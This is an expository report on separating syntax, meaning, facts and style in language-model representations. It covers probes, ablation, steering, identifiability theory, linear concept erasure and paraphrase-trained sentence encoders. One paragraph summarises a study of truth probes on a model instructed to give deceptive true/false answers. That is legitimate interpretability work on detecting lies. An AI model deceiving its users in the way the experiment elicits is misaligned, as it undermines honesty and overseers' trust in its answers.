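# Separating Syntax, Meaning, Facts and Style in Language Model Representations

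## What it means to separate syntax, meaning, facts and style

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word is. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers in current models. A stack of layers then processes these vectors. In the transformer, the design behind most language models today, each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it received. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of language models, describes this running sum as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. A token's vector at a given layer is called its representation, or hidden state. To get one vector for a whole sentence, researchers average the vectors of its tokens,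 join them end to end, or take the last one.

A language model's design does not reserve some of the numbers in its representations for grammar and others for meaning. To predict the next word, the model needs several kinds of information together. It uses grammar to choose between "is" and "are", facts to choose between "Pluto" and "Neptune", and style to choose between "discovered" and "spotted". Training rewards only the prediction, so the model can mix this information in any way that predicts well. Researchers have tried to separate it after training, and to train models that keep it separate from the start. This report examines whether the resulting separation is real, how complete it is and what drawbacks it has.

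A model rarely represents a property with a single number in the vector. Barez and colleagues explain that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. A common but unproven explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. So researchers look for directions instead. A direction is a line through the space of representations, given by a vector v. The reading of a representation h along it is the dot product h·v, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the results. Under the linear representation hypothesis, the reading along the right direction measures how strongly a concept is present, and adding the direction to h makes the model behave as if the concept were stronger. Barez and colleagues treat this as an approximation that holds in some settings. Some concepts need several directions, and the set of all combinations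 of those directions is called a subspace. The days of the week, for instance, form a circle, which takes two directions.

### One sentence changed four ways

| Changed on purpose | Sentence | What moves with it |
|---|---|---|
| (original) | Clyde Tombaugh discovered Pluto in 1930. | |
| Syntax | Pluto was discovered by Clyde Tombaugh in 1930. | Emphasis, and the tone becomes a little more formal |
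| Meaning | Richard Nixon visited China in 1972. | Every fact |
| One fact | Clyde Tombaugh discovered Pluto in 1950. | Meaning |
| Style | So this guy Clyde Tombaugh goes and spots Pluto, back in 1930. | Syntax, and some meaning: "this guy" suggests the reader has never heard of him |

Only the syntax row comes close to changing one property alone. Style consists largely of choices among constructions and words, so a vector that captured style without any syntax would leave out most of what makes a text casual or stiff.

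Facts overlap with meaning because a good paraphrase has to keep the date, so a vector that holds the whole meaning of the sentence also holds its factual claims. The false version with 1950 is as grammatical and clear as the true one and in the same register, so telling them apart requires knowledge of the world. "Separating facts" can therefore mean either separating what a text claims from how it is worded, or separating a model's knowledge of the world from its command of the language.

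To study one property at a time, researchers build matched sentences. For syntax, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, pair "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" with "A clever fox hid behind a bush", which has the same sequence of word classes but an unrelated meaning. For meaning, they pair a sentence with its paraphrase or its translations. The word-class sequence only approximates syntax. "I ate the mango with a spoon" and "I liked the plot with a twist" have the same sequence, but "with a spoon" modifies "ate", while "with a twist" modifies "the plot". Acevedo and colleagues checked samples of their templates by hand and found that this rarely caused problems.

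Linguists disagree about whether syntax and meaning are separate. The generative tradition that began with Noam Chomsky holds that syntax is autonomous, in that its rules can be stated without reference to meaning, so a sentence can be grammatical but nonsensical. Functionalists, among whom Acevedo and colleagues count William Croft, Alan Cruse and Adele Goldberg, regard the two as strongly entangled. In "she sneezed the napkin off the table", the idea that the sneeze moved the napkin comes from the construction, because "sneeze" alone does not mean moving something. Brain imaging studies have not resolved this disagreement, and extensive searches of the human language network have found no small regions that reliably handle one and not the other. Researchers can now also look for a separation in language models, which are trained with no linguistic theory built in, but any separation they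 find would describe a good way to predict text and might not describe how people process language.

Most of the interest in separating them is more practical. It would help explain a model's answer by showing which part of the representation encoded the grammar and which part encoded the claim. It would also help control the model, for example by making its tone friendlier without changing the content. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes the ideal case, in which unrelated concepts lie at right angles and a push along one leaves the others unchanged. Real models fall short of this, and steering towards a style can make their answers less truthful ("Steering style and truth separately while a model writes"). Separation would also help with checking facts, since a detector that reads truth from hidden states should classify a claim the same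 way in legal prose and in slang.

### What a disentanglement objective asks for

Training a separation starts by dividing the representation into blocks: z_A for one property, z_B for another, and usually a remainder for everything else. The training loss then has the general form

loss = L_A(z_A) + L_B(z_B) + λ · leakage(z_A, z_B)

The first two terms require each block to be sufficient, meaning that its own property can be recovered from that block alone. The last term penalizes information about one property in the other property's block, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

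Where labels exist, sufficiency can mean that a small classifier predicts the label from the block. Otherwise researchers mostly use a contrastive loss on matched texts. For a sentence x with a matched partner x⁺, one such loss is

−log [ exp(sim(z(x), z(x⁺))/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(z(x), z(xⱼ))/τ) ]

where sim is the cosine similarity, the sum runs over the texts in the comparison set, and τ, the temperature, sets how sharply the loss punishes near misses. It falls as x moves closer to its partner than to the rest. For a syntax block, the partner has the same template and a different meaning, so any meaning left in the block tends to hold the pair apart. That already discourages leakage, but it does not rule it out. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026), a paper on robot control, trains one encoder for the task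 and another for the surroundings, each on its own kind of pair, and notes that the two can still hold overlapping information unless something further prevents it.

*RePercENT* (2026), a paper on learning from several kinds of data at once, penalizes cross-covariance, the tendency of numbers in one block to rise and fall with numbers in the other. This penalty detects only linear dependence. If one block holds x and the other holds x², with x distributed symmetrically around zero, their covariance is zero even though x determines x². The robotics paper goes further by pushing the two blocks, joined together, towards a standard Gaussian distribution, which it checks by projecting them onto many random directions. If the blocks are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance implies independence. This method works less well for properties that have a few distinct kinds, such as sentence templates, because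 the kinds form clusters and clustered data is not Gaussian.

If the properties are correlated in the training text, the terms of the loss conflict. For example, if nearly all the casual sentences are short, length helps identify style but also carries information about syntax, so training must give up some sufficiency or some separation.

### Three grades of separation

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, classify separations by how much one must transform a finished representation to reveal them. They multiply the representation h by a matrix Q and divide the result into two blocks and a remainder. The classes differ in the kind of matrix allowed for Q.

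- **By neuron.** Q may only reorder the numbers. Separation at this grade means that each property has its own neurons.
- **By orthogonal subspace.** Q may rotate the space, which keeps all lengths and angles. The two properties then occupy subspaces at right angles, although every neuron may take part in both.
- **By invertible linear map.** Q may also stretch and shear, provided that the step can be undone. The subspaces may now lean towards each other. Saha and colleagues limit the distortion through the condition number of Q, the ratio of its greatest stretch to its smallest.

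Each grade includes the one before it, so the strictest grade at which a separation succeeds gives the most information about how the network is organised.

The grades of separation give different results in practice. Saha and colleagues trained small recurrent networks of 256 units on eleven simple cognitive tasks and looked for a double dissociation between two tasks with nothing in common. Their index is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops, with a floor of zero. In networks whose units used the softplus function, which is flat on one side and rises on the other, separation by neuron scored 0.59. With the S-shaped tanh function, it scored 0.00, while orthogonal subspaces scored 0.37 and an invertible map 0.47. In another task, where the network had to judge either motion or colour, only the invertible map worked. Removing the motion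 subspace cut accuracy on motion by about 39% and accuracy on colour by less than 4%. The section "Syntax and meaning inside ordinary language models" covers the same method applied to frozen language models.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose the space has two dimensions, with a style direction s = (1, 0) and a truth direction t = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6, so they are not perpendicular. If we measure truth as the projection onto t and then add 2s to make the text more casual, the truth measurement rises by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, even though no claim in the text has changed.

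One repair is to subtract the truth direction's s component, which leaves t − 0.6s = (0, 0.8), a vector orthogonal to style. Adding any amount of s then no longer changes the truth reading. But the subtraction also reduces the squared length from 1 to 0.64, because it assigns to style the 36% that lay along the style axis.

The other repair is to write every representation as a·s + b·t instead of measuring at right angles. For h = (x, y), this gives b = 1.25y and a = x − 0.75y. For example, the point (2.6, 0.8) is exactly 2s + 1t. Adding 2s raises a by 2 and leaves b unchanged. No information is lost, because h can be recovered exactly from a and b.

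*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) draws the same arrangement with "cat" and "happy" as the features, and distinguishes the vector that represents a feature from the vector that reads it. In the example, (0.6, 0.8) represents truth and (0, 1.25) reads it. To read a feature without interference from the others, its reading vector must be orthogonal to their representation vectors, but the representation vectors need not be orthogonal to one another. The paper even constructs cases in which all the representation vectors point in nearly the same direction and a linear reading still recovers every feature to within a small error. A steering vector is used to write a feature and a probe to read one, so they are different kinds of object even when a program stores both as lists of the same length. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group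 Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that they transform differently under a change of coordinates, and that comparing them by angle assumes a particular geometry.

The second repair works for any two directions that are not parallel, so it would work just as well if we replaced truth with a random direction. Finding that some linear map separates two directions is therefore weak evidence about a model on its own. The repair has a drawback only when there is noise. The reading vector for b has length 1.25, so it amplifies noise by 25%. If the cosine between s and t were 0.99, it would amplify noise by a factor of about 7, and the condition number would rise from 2 to about 14. Limiting the condition number would thus rule out directions that are nearly parallel.

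Near-orthogonality can also easily arise by chance. Two random directions in a space of d dimensions have a typical cosine of about 1/√d, or 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. Yao and colleagues point out that an invertible linear map preserves subspaces and their overlaps but not right angles, so orthogonality depends on how angles are measured as well as on the representation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, unrestricted maps, which need not be linear, can match any neural network to any algorithm.

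A flexible linear map does not seem able to create a double dissociation that isn't already in the network. In the motion-and-colour networks, the maps Saha and colleagues learned scored 0.26 on average, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with exactly the same stretches and 0.01 for maps trained on shuffled answers. For pairs of tasks that share part of their computation, the best score at any setting was about 0.05. A causal result on fresh data is therefore much stronger evidence than the geometry alone.

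### Four tests and what they can show

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from representations. If it succeeds, the representations contain information about that property in a form the probe can extract. Since a powerful probe can also learn accidental patterns, careful researchers train a second one on random labels and report the gap between the two accuracies. Even with this control, a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that in trials where a model gave the wrong value for a variable, a linear probe on the final layer still recovered the right one 74% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. If a linear probe detects no style in the meaning block, a nonlinear one may still detect some, so a claim of zero leakage holds only for the probes tried.

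Nearest-neighbour retrieval needs no classifier. Saha and colleagues take a sentence, one paraphrase of it and 70 sentences that share its template, and check which lie closest to it in each block. They then repeat the test with one template match and 70 paraphrases. Their syntax score is the syntactic block's success at finding template matches minus the semantic block's, divided by the syntactic block's success. It is 0 when both blocks do equally well and 1 when the semantic block never finds a match. Acevedo and colleagues use a related test, which checks whether sentences that are neighbours in one set have matched partners that are neighbours in the other. Retrieval tests the layout of a whole block, whereas a probe may rely on one faint direction within it. However, shared vocabulary can inflate the result, because paraphrases tend to repeat words, and neither retrieval nor a probe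 shows what the model goes on to use.

Ablation removes part of a representation and measures how much performance drops. For a single direction w, the new representation is h − (h·w/|w|²)w, which has no component along w. For a block, the experimenter sets its numbers to zero and maps the result back to the original space. The strongest outcome is a double dissociation, in which removing each of two parts harms a different task, since damage to only one task might just mean that task is more fragile. Ablation can overturn a good probe result. In the motion-and-colour networks, single axes predicted the strength of the motion and colour signals well (R² of 0.77 and 0.76, where 1 is perfect), and the two axes were almost exactly orthogonal, but removing them changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A null result needs the same caution as a failed probe, because the model may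 hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. A positive result can mislead if the ablation also removed other properties.

The last test is to change the representation while the model runs and look at the effect on what it writes. This test works for ablation and also for steering, which adds a multiple of a vector v to the representation h to give h + αv. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) does both with verb number (singular or plural). Erasing a linear subspace removed most of the information about number, and for at least one concept, changing the component inside the subspace controlled which word the model produced.

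Tests of behaviour and tests of a readout can give different answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and split the representation into thousands of learned directions. They then removed small sets of these directions while the model, instructed to deceive, answered "True" or "False" to factual statements. Removing directions that mattered only for the probe changed its reading most but flipped only 6% of the answers. Removing directions that mattered for both the probe and the model flipped 13% to 27%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. On held-out statements, the gap between the shared and probe-only directions narrowed to 12% against 8.5%, so the ordering is better established than the size of the gap. Nearly all the flips were from "True" to "False" (86, against 4 the other way, in one sample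 of 800), and the answers became no more accurate.

A behavioural test of separation has to check both that a style vector changes the style and that it leaves the claims unchanged. Passing this test is good evidence that the vector influences the model's output, but weaker evidence about how the model's representations are structured. Barez and colleagues warn that a steering vector can affect several features together or produce the intended result through an unintended mechanism, and that a vector found on one kind of text may fail on another.

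## What theory says can be separated, and from what data

How well training can separate syntax, meaning, facts and style depends on the data. Separation is hardest when the text has no labels and no matched sentences. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no amount of such data can identify the underlying factors without assumptions about both the model and the data.

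"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" models data with a process that draws independent factors z = (z₁, …, z_d) and then produces an observation x from them. The learning method receives only x. The paper proves that, for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one maps f give f(z) the same distribution as z, even though every entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z.

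### Why a rotation hides the factors

Suppose a text has two factors, formality z₁ and technicality z₂, which are independent and follow the standard normal distribution. Define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

This rotates the plane by 45 degrees. Both new variables have mean 0 and variance 1. They are jointly Gaussian with covariance (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so they are independent. Therefore u has the same distribution as z.

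Let G be the process that turns z into text. A second process, G′, could start from u, rotate it back to z and then apply G. Any given text is equally likely under both processes, but neither factor in G′ is formality, because raising formality by 1 raises u₁ by 0.71 and lowers u₂ by 0.71. An encoder that recovers z perfectly is therefore fully disentangled if G produced the text but fully entangled if G′ did, and we cannot tell which process it was by collecting more text.

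Gaussian factors are a special case because their cloud of points is round, so rotating it leaves it unchanged. Two uniform factors fill a square, and rotating it gives a diamond, which a learning method could detect. That is why independent component analysis, an older statistical technique, can recover independent non-Gaussian factors from a linear mixture. Locatello and colleagues use a nonlinear map that mixes the factors thoroughly but still fills the original square. They convert each factor to its percentile and the percentile to a normal value, rotate the normal values, and then reverse both conversions. Their proof covers only independent factors, but they expect a similar result for correlated factors, such as those of real text.

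The theorem does not rule out that real data and real networks have some structure that favours the right answer. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) summarises a test of this with more than 12,000 models, six training methods and seven image data sets. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the results, and random seeds and settings seemed to matter more. Settings that had worked on one data set beat a random choice on another only 59.3% of the time. The researchers found no way to tell a good training run from a bad one without labels.

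### What matched pairs add

Pairs of observations that share some factors and differ in others can make the two groups separable. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma et al., 2021) splits the factors into a block c that both members of a pair share and a block s that may change. It calls c content and s style, but the proof does not depend on what the blocks contain. For two sentences with the same template and unrelated meanings, the template is c and the meaning is s.

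Each pair has the form x = f(c, s) and x̃ = f(c, s̃). The main assumptions are:

- c is exactly the same in both members of every pair.
- f is smooth and invertible, so an observation determines both c and s.
- The factors vary continuously, and essentially every combination of c and s has a positive probability density.
- Every variable in s has some chance of changing, and when it changes it can take any value close to its current one.

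The two blocks may be correlated, and c may influence s. The encoder g maps each observation to a point in a cube with as many dimensions as c, and training minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

The first term is the average squared distance between the outputs for a pair. An encoder could bring it to zero by sending every observation to the same point, so the second term rewards high entropy H, which is greatest when the outputs fill the cube evenly. An encoder that uses all of c and nothing else can optimize both terms. Conversely, any encoder that optimizes both cannot depend on s, because then some pairs would have different outputs. It must also keep all of c to fill the cube evenly. With many comparison texts, the usual contrastive loss approximates this objective, and its denominator has the effect of the entropy term.

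The proof guarantees only that the learned block is h(c) for some unknown invertible function h. If c consists of a topic and a date, the block could hold their sum and difference, or a curved mixture. The block keeps all the information in c, but neither coordinate is the date, and a linear probe for the date may fail. So the rotation problem remains within the block. The objective also doesn't produce a style block, which would require other pairs that share a style and differ in content.

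The learned block can even predict style well. Von Kügelgen and colleagues simulated data with five content and five style variables and tried to predict both from the learned block. When all the variables were independent, the block predicted content almost perfectly and style hardly at all (R² of 0.07 or less). When content influenced style and the variables within each block were correlated, R² was 0.99 for content and 0.80 for style. This is consistent with the theorem, which requires only that the block stay the same when style changes and content does not. A probe can still infer style from the content in the block, so a high probe score for correlated properties does not prove that the separation failed.

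In the same simulations, a block with too few dimensions held a mixture of some of the content, and one with too many encoded style in the spare dimensions, because that raised the entropy.

### Whether text meets the assumptions

The choice of training pairs in effect defines what counts as content, and paraphrases rarely preserve content exactly. "She managed to open the door" implies that opening it was difficult, and "She opened the door" does not. If the training pairs treat these sentences as equivalent, the difficulty becomes part of s and the encoder learns to discard it. Conversely, if a paraphrasing program always keeps sentences at about the same length, length wrongly becomes part of c.

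An encoder can fail to represent a property even when both members of every training pair share it. Von Kügelgen and colleagues trained an encoder on pairs of rendered images that always showed the same type of object. When the images in a pair differed only by colour distortion, a linear classifier scored 0.42 at identifying the type of object from the learned block. When they also differed by small crops, it scored 1.00. Without the crops, the encoder seems to have matched the pairs by other things they shared. The same could happen in text, where an encoder could match many paraphrases by the rare words they share without representing who did what to whom. This is a concern for every paraphrase loss ("Sentence encoders with separate vectors for syntax and meaning").

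Facts that occur mostly in one style are a milder problem. Drug dosages appear mainly in clinical prose, and the theorem allows such correlations as long as the other combinations are possible. If dosages never appeared in casual prose, no pair would contain the fact without the style, and the encoder could keep the clinical register as part of the content without penalty. Rewriting some of the dosage passages in casual prose would add the missing combinations. With a finite amount of text, rare combinations may be nearly as bad as absent ones.

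Syntax and meaning fit the assumptions worst. "The dog that chased the cat ran" and "The dog chased the cat that ran" contain the same words, but the structure determines which animal ran. A writer can switch between active and passive and keep the meaning, but most changes of structure alter it. Some meanings also rule out some structures. "If it rains, the match is off" needs two clauses, so it has no counterpart among one-clause templates. At most, the theorem could support separating meaning from the choices of construction that leave it intact, not from syntax as a whole.

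Text is also discrete, and it does not always reveal the factors behind it, such as the speaker's tone and intent. "Great job" can be sincere or sarcastic, and no encoder can tell which from those two words. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) make this objection to earlier theories in *I Predict Therefore I Am*. Their own theory uses discrete factors and allows some ambiguity, so its conclusions hold only approximately.

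### What next-token prediction determines

Ordinary language models learn without matched pairs, but their training text isn't quite unlabelled in Locatello's sense, because each context comes with the token that follows it. The last step of such a model computes

p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x)·g(y))

where f(x) is the final representation of the context x and g(y) is a learned vector for the token y. Suppose a second model, with f′ and g′, assigns exactly the same probabilities. Then f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)) for every token y and a fixed reference token y₀. If the vectors of each model span the space, these equations have only one solution, f(x) = A f′(x) for an invertible matrix A. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, who build on this known result, note that GPT-2 easily has enough tokens, with a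 vocabulary of about 50,000.

If a linear probe can read a property from the final layer of one model, a linear probe can therefore read it equally well from the final layer of the other. Any separation by an invertible linear map also carries over, but separation by neuron or by right angles may not. The result covers only the final layer, whereas much of the work on syntax and facts concerns earlier layers.

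Two separately trained models never predict exactly the same probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues proved that even when the KL divergence between two models, the usual measure of this difference, is arbitrarily small, there may be no linear map between their representations. KL gives little weight to improbable tokens, so large changes there barely affect it. Two models can therefore both reach a nearly perfect training loss and still have differently organised representations.

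Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, found that if two models' logits, the scores before they become probabilities, are close on average, their representations must be close to linearly related. A small KL divergence implies this only if it is about as small as the least likely token's probability, which is at most 0.00002 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. In an experiment on images, small models trained to match a larger model's logits kept more of the linear structure of its concepts than those trained to minimize KL divergence, which lost much of it. If independently trained language models turn out to separate syntax from meaning in the same way, their similar predictions alone do not explain it.

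Liu and colleagues ask what the final representation contains. They assume that discrete concepts generate the text, that the context nearly determines those concepts, and that the concepts' probabilities vary little from one token to another. Under these conditions the representation is approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities of the possible combinations of concepts, given the context. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, derive a version with separate terms for each concept:

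f(x) ≈ A [log p(z₁ | x); …; log p(z_ℓ | x)] + b

This would explain why linear probes work so often. It also shows why the readout for one concept can still correlate with another concept, even after the two are perfectly unmixed. For example, if contracts are usually formal, mentioning a contract makes formality more probable wherever the wording leaves the register unclear.

The matrix A is unknown, and there may be more concepts than dimensions, so many unmixings fit the same representations. Liu and colleagues choose among them by assuming sparsity, meaning that only a few concepts are active in any one context. They caution that several sparse solutions can still fit equally well and that some may capture noise.

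Steering vectors have a similar ambiguity. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, report that adding an orthogonal perturbation to a steering vector barely changed its effect across several models and traits. So a vector that makes a model's prose more formal may be one of many that would.

### Finding concepts from changes in behaviour

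*Causal Differentiating Concepts*, by Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, uses a different kind of sparsity to avoid the impossibility result. The method needs no concept labels, but the inputs must be sorted into classes by how the model responds. An expert can sort them, or the classes can come from clustering the model's output probabilities.

In their example, a model reads a short biography and judges whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It usually answers yes for lawyers and no for painters. For occupations in the middle, such as accountants, it answers yes more often for men. This gives four classes of behaviour, which depend on two concepts, occupation and gender.

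The method compresses the final layer into a few coordinates ẑ and trains them with two losses. The first rewards predicting the behaviour class from ẑ with a log-linear formula. If the true concepts determine the class in the same way, this recovers them up to an affine map, that is, a linear map plus a shift, so they may still be rotated. The second loss looks for examples xₖ and xₗ from two classes that make

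‖ẑ(xₗ) − ẑ(xₖ) − δₖₗ‖²

small, where δₖₗ has only one nonzero entry. Its justification is the key assumption that for every concept there is some pair of classes that differ in that concept alone. The two middle-income classes, for instance, differ only in gender.

This constraint rules out the rotation. In the earlier example, a change in formality alone was (1, 0) in the original coordinates but (0.71, −0.71) in the rotated ones, which breaks the constraint because both entries are nonzero. Goyal and colleagues prove that the two losses together recover the concepts up to their order and scale, a much stronger result than von Kügelgen's recovery of a whole block.

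The researchers tested the method on real biographies with simulated answers. Their disentanglement score is 1 when each learned coordinate captures at most one true concept. With Llama-3.1-8B, the method scored 0.86, and the same compression without the second loss scored 0.05. Sparse autoencoders, which break a representation into thousands of rarely active features, reached 0.76 at best, even when the researchers used the true concepts to pick the features. Those autoencoders were not trained to predict the behaviour, so the comparison favours the new method. The simulated answers also satisfied the key assumption by design. In a test on a real behaviour, refusing harmful requests, the two coordinates looked like harmfulness and topic, but the researchers had no ground truth to check them against.

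Finding a style coordinate this way would require two classes of behaviour that differ only in style. If the model responds the same way to formal and casual requests, keeping information about style does not reduce the first loss.

### Erasing a labelled property

Labels for a property make it possible to remove the property without finding the true factors. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) shows that a linear predictor can learn nothing about a label from a representation if and only if every class has the same mean representation. This condition is equivalent to every entry of the representation having zero covariance with the label.

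One direction of the proof is short. For a convex loss, such as the cross-entropy used to train most classifiers, replacing each point with its class mean never increases a linear predictor's average loss. If all the class means are equal, this makes all the points identical, so the predictor can do no better than a constant answer.

LEACE makes the means equal with the formula

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

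where μ is the overall mean. W rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction, P projects it onto the directions that covary with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result removes the label's linear trace. Of all the affine edits that do this, LEACE moves the data least in mean squared distance. Erasing 18 part-of-speech classes from BERT, an early language model, removed only 17 dimensions, whereas an older iterative method removed 360 and still left some of the information.

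Belrose and colleagues also erased part of speech from every layer of several models, fitting each eraser to the states produced by the earlier edits. LLaMA 7B's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. This is good evidence that the model uses grammatical categories in a linear form, but the size of the effect is harder to interpret. Pythia 12B's loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 that a model can achieve using token frequencies alone, so the edits probably disrupted more than grammar.

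The guarantee covers convex losses, but not every way of using a linear score. Suppose that after erasure every casual text has a reading of 0, while 90% of formal texts have a reading of 1 and the other 10% have −9. Both means are 0, so logistic regression learns nothing. But a formal text outranks a casual one 90% of the time, and a cut-off at 0.5 classifies 95% of a balanced sample correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes this point about ranking and distinguishes erasure over a whole data set from erasure within each class of a task. If formal texts have higher readings than casual ones in law and lower readings in sport, the overall means can be equal while a probe trained only on legal text still detects the style.

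Orthogonal deflation subtracts one direction from another ("Steering style and truth separately while a model writes"). It has no such guarantee, because making two vectors perpendicular does not make any class means equal.

After LEACE, nonlinear classifiers can recover the erased property more easily than linear ones can, because zero covariance still allows nonlinear dependence, as with x and x². Earlier researchers tried to erase nonlinear information too, but an eraser built against one family of nonlinear classifiers did not work well against others. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that stopping every nonlinear classifier without damaging the rest of the representation is computationally intractable, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the representation could effectively encrypt the property.

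## Sentence encoders with separate vectors for syntax and meaning

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *A Multi-Task Approach for Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in Sentence Representations*, built the first neural model that gives each sentence one vector for syntax and another for meaning. They wanted to find sentences that are similar only in syntax or only in meaning. They set out to measure how far simple training losses would separate the two vectors, and did not expect the separation to be complete.

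Their model is a variational autoencoder. An autoencoder compresses its input into a short vector and then rebuilds the input from that vector. In the variational kind, the encoder produces a probability distribution over vectors, and the decoder works from a random sample. Chen's model has two encoders, which produce a meaning vector y and a syntax vector z of 50 numbers each, and one decoder that receives both. Training maximises

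E[log p(x | y, z)] − KL(q(y | x) ‖ p(y)) − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the sentence x. The other two penalise differences between each encoder's distribution q and a prior p that is the same for every sentence, which limits how much information each vector can carry. The prior for z is a standard Gaussian. The meaning vector lies on a sphere, so only its direction can vary, which suits comparison by cosine similarity.

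This objective treats y and z almost alike, so it doesn't lead either one to specialize in meaning or syntax. When the model was trained with this objective alone, the two vectors performed about as well as each other on both meaning and syntax, as one would expect from the impossibility theorem ("What theory says can be separated, and from what data"). Chen and colleagues therefore added three losses.

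### The paraphrase and word-position losses

The paraphrase reconstruction loss takes two paraphrases, x₁ and x₂, and swaps their meaning vectors:

−log p(x₁ | y₂, z₁) − log p(x₂ | y₁, z₂)

The decoder has to rebuild x₁ from x₁'s syntax vector, z₁, and x₂'s meaning vector, so z₁ must carry whatever differs between the two sentences. But z₁ is computed from x₁, so it could also hold the meaning of x₁ without increasing this loss, and only the limit on its capacity discourages this.

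The discriminative paraphrase loss applies to the meaning vectors alone:

max(0, δ − d(x₁, x₂) + d(x₁, n₁)) + max(0, δ − d(x₁, x₂) + d(x₂, n₂))

Here d is the cosine similarity between two sentences' meaning vectors, and n₁ and n₂ are the most similar non-paraphrases in a pool of 20 training batches. The loss reaches zero when the paraphrases are more similar to each other than to n₁ and n₂ by a margin of δ.

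The word-position loss trains the syntax vector:

−Σᵢ log softmax(f([eᵢ; z]))ᵢ

A small network f takes a word's embedding eᵢ and z, and predicts the word's position i in the sentence. Earlier work had found that word order contributes little to scores on tests of semantic similarity, so Chen and colleagues treated order as mainly syntactic.

They trained on half a million pairs of English paraphrases and tested each vector on both meaning and syntax. For meaning, they correlated the cosine similarity of sentence pairs with human ratings. For syntax, they found each test sentence's nearest neighbour among parsed sentences of the same length, copied the neighbour's parse tree, and scored how many of its labelled phrases were correct (F1). Copying the tree of a random neighbour gives an F1 of 19.2, and copying the best available tree gives 71.1.

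| Training | Meaning score of meaning vector | Meaning score of syntax vector | Parse score of meaning vector | Parse score of syntax vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 45.5 | 40.8 | 25.2 | 25.0 |
| With all three losses | 72.3 | 20.1 | 25.4 | 29.3 |
| With all three losses and LSTMs | 72.9 | 11.3 | 25.3 | 38.8 |

In the first two rows, both encoders average word embeddings, and the decoder predicts an unordered bag of words. In the last row, the syntax encoder and the decoder are LSTMs, recurrent networks that process words in order.

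The losses removed most of the meaning from the syntax vector, whose correlation with human ratings fell from 40.8% to 11.3%. The word-position loss alone, which uses no paraphrases, lowered that correlation to 28.1% and raised the meaning vector's score to 51.5%. But the meaning vector's parse score stayed at about 25 throughout. A word-averaging model with no syntax vector scored 25.5, so by this measure the separation removed no syntax from the meaning vector.

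A second syntax test, which counts the edits needed to turn the neighbour's tree into the correct one, gives a slightly different result. For the meaning vector, the count rose from 109.3 to 114.6, closer to the 121.4 of a random neighbour. This test lets neighbours differ in length, so the meaning vector may have lost little more than information about sentence length.

The meaning encoder averages words even in the LSTM version, so "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" have identical meaning vectors. Only the syntax vector could record who bit whom. The human-rated test rarely depends on such distinctions, which helps explain how a vector without word order can score so well. Chen's model comes closer to separating word choice from arrangement than to separating meaning from syntax as linguists use the terms.

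With that qualification, the separation did not lower scores on these tests. The meaning vector slightly outperformed word averaging trained only to recognise paraphrases (72.9 against 71.9), and the versions with the widest gap between the vectors also had the best scores. Chen and colleagues found it extremely difficult to separate syntax from meaning when the two encoders shared a set of word embeddings, at least with the word-averaging encoders.

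The nearest neighbours show what each vector learned. For "you're gonna save her life", the nearest sentence by meaning was "you will save her", and the nearest by syntax was "you're gonna give a speech". The second match shares the query's opening words as well as its structure, so some of the syntax score may come from shared wording. *Leveraging Natural Supervision for Language Representation Learning and Generation* (Chen, 2022) extended the framework to text generation, with a model that expresses the meaning of one sentence in the syntax of another.

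### A syntax vector from substituted words

In *Unsupervised Distillation of Syntactic Information from Contextualized Word Representations*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) looked for syntax in the representations of two existing language models, ELMo and BERT, rather than training encoders from scratch as Chen did. They also reversed the matching by using sentence pairs that share a structure but differ in meaning.

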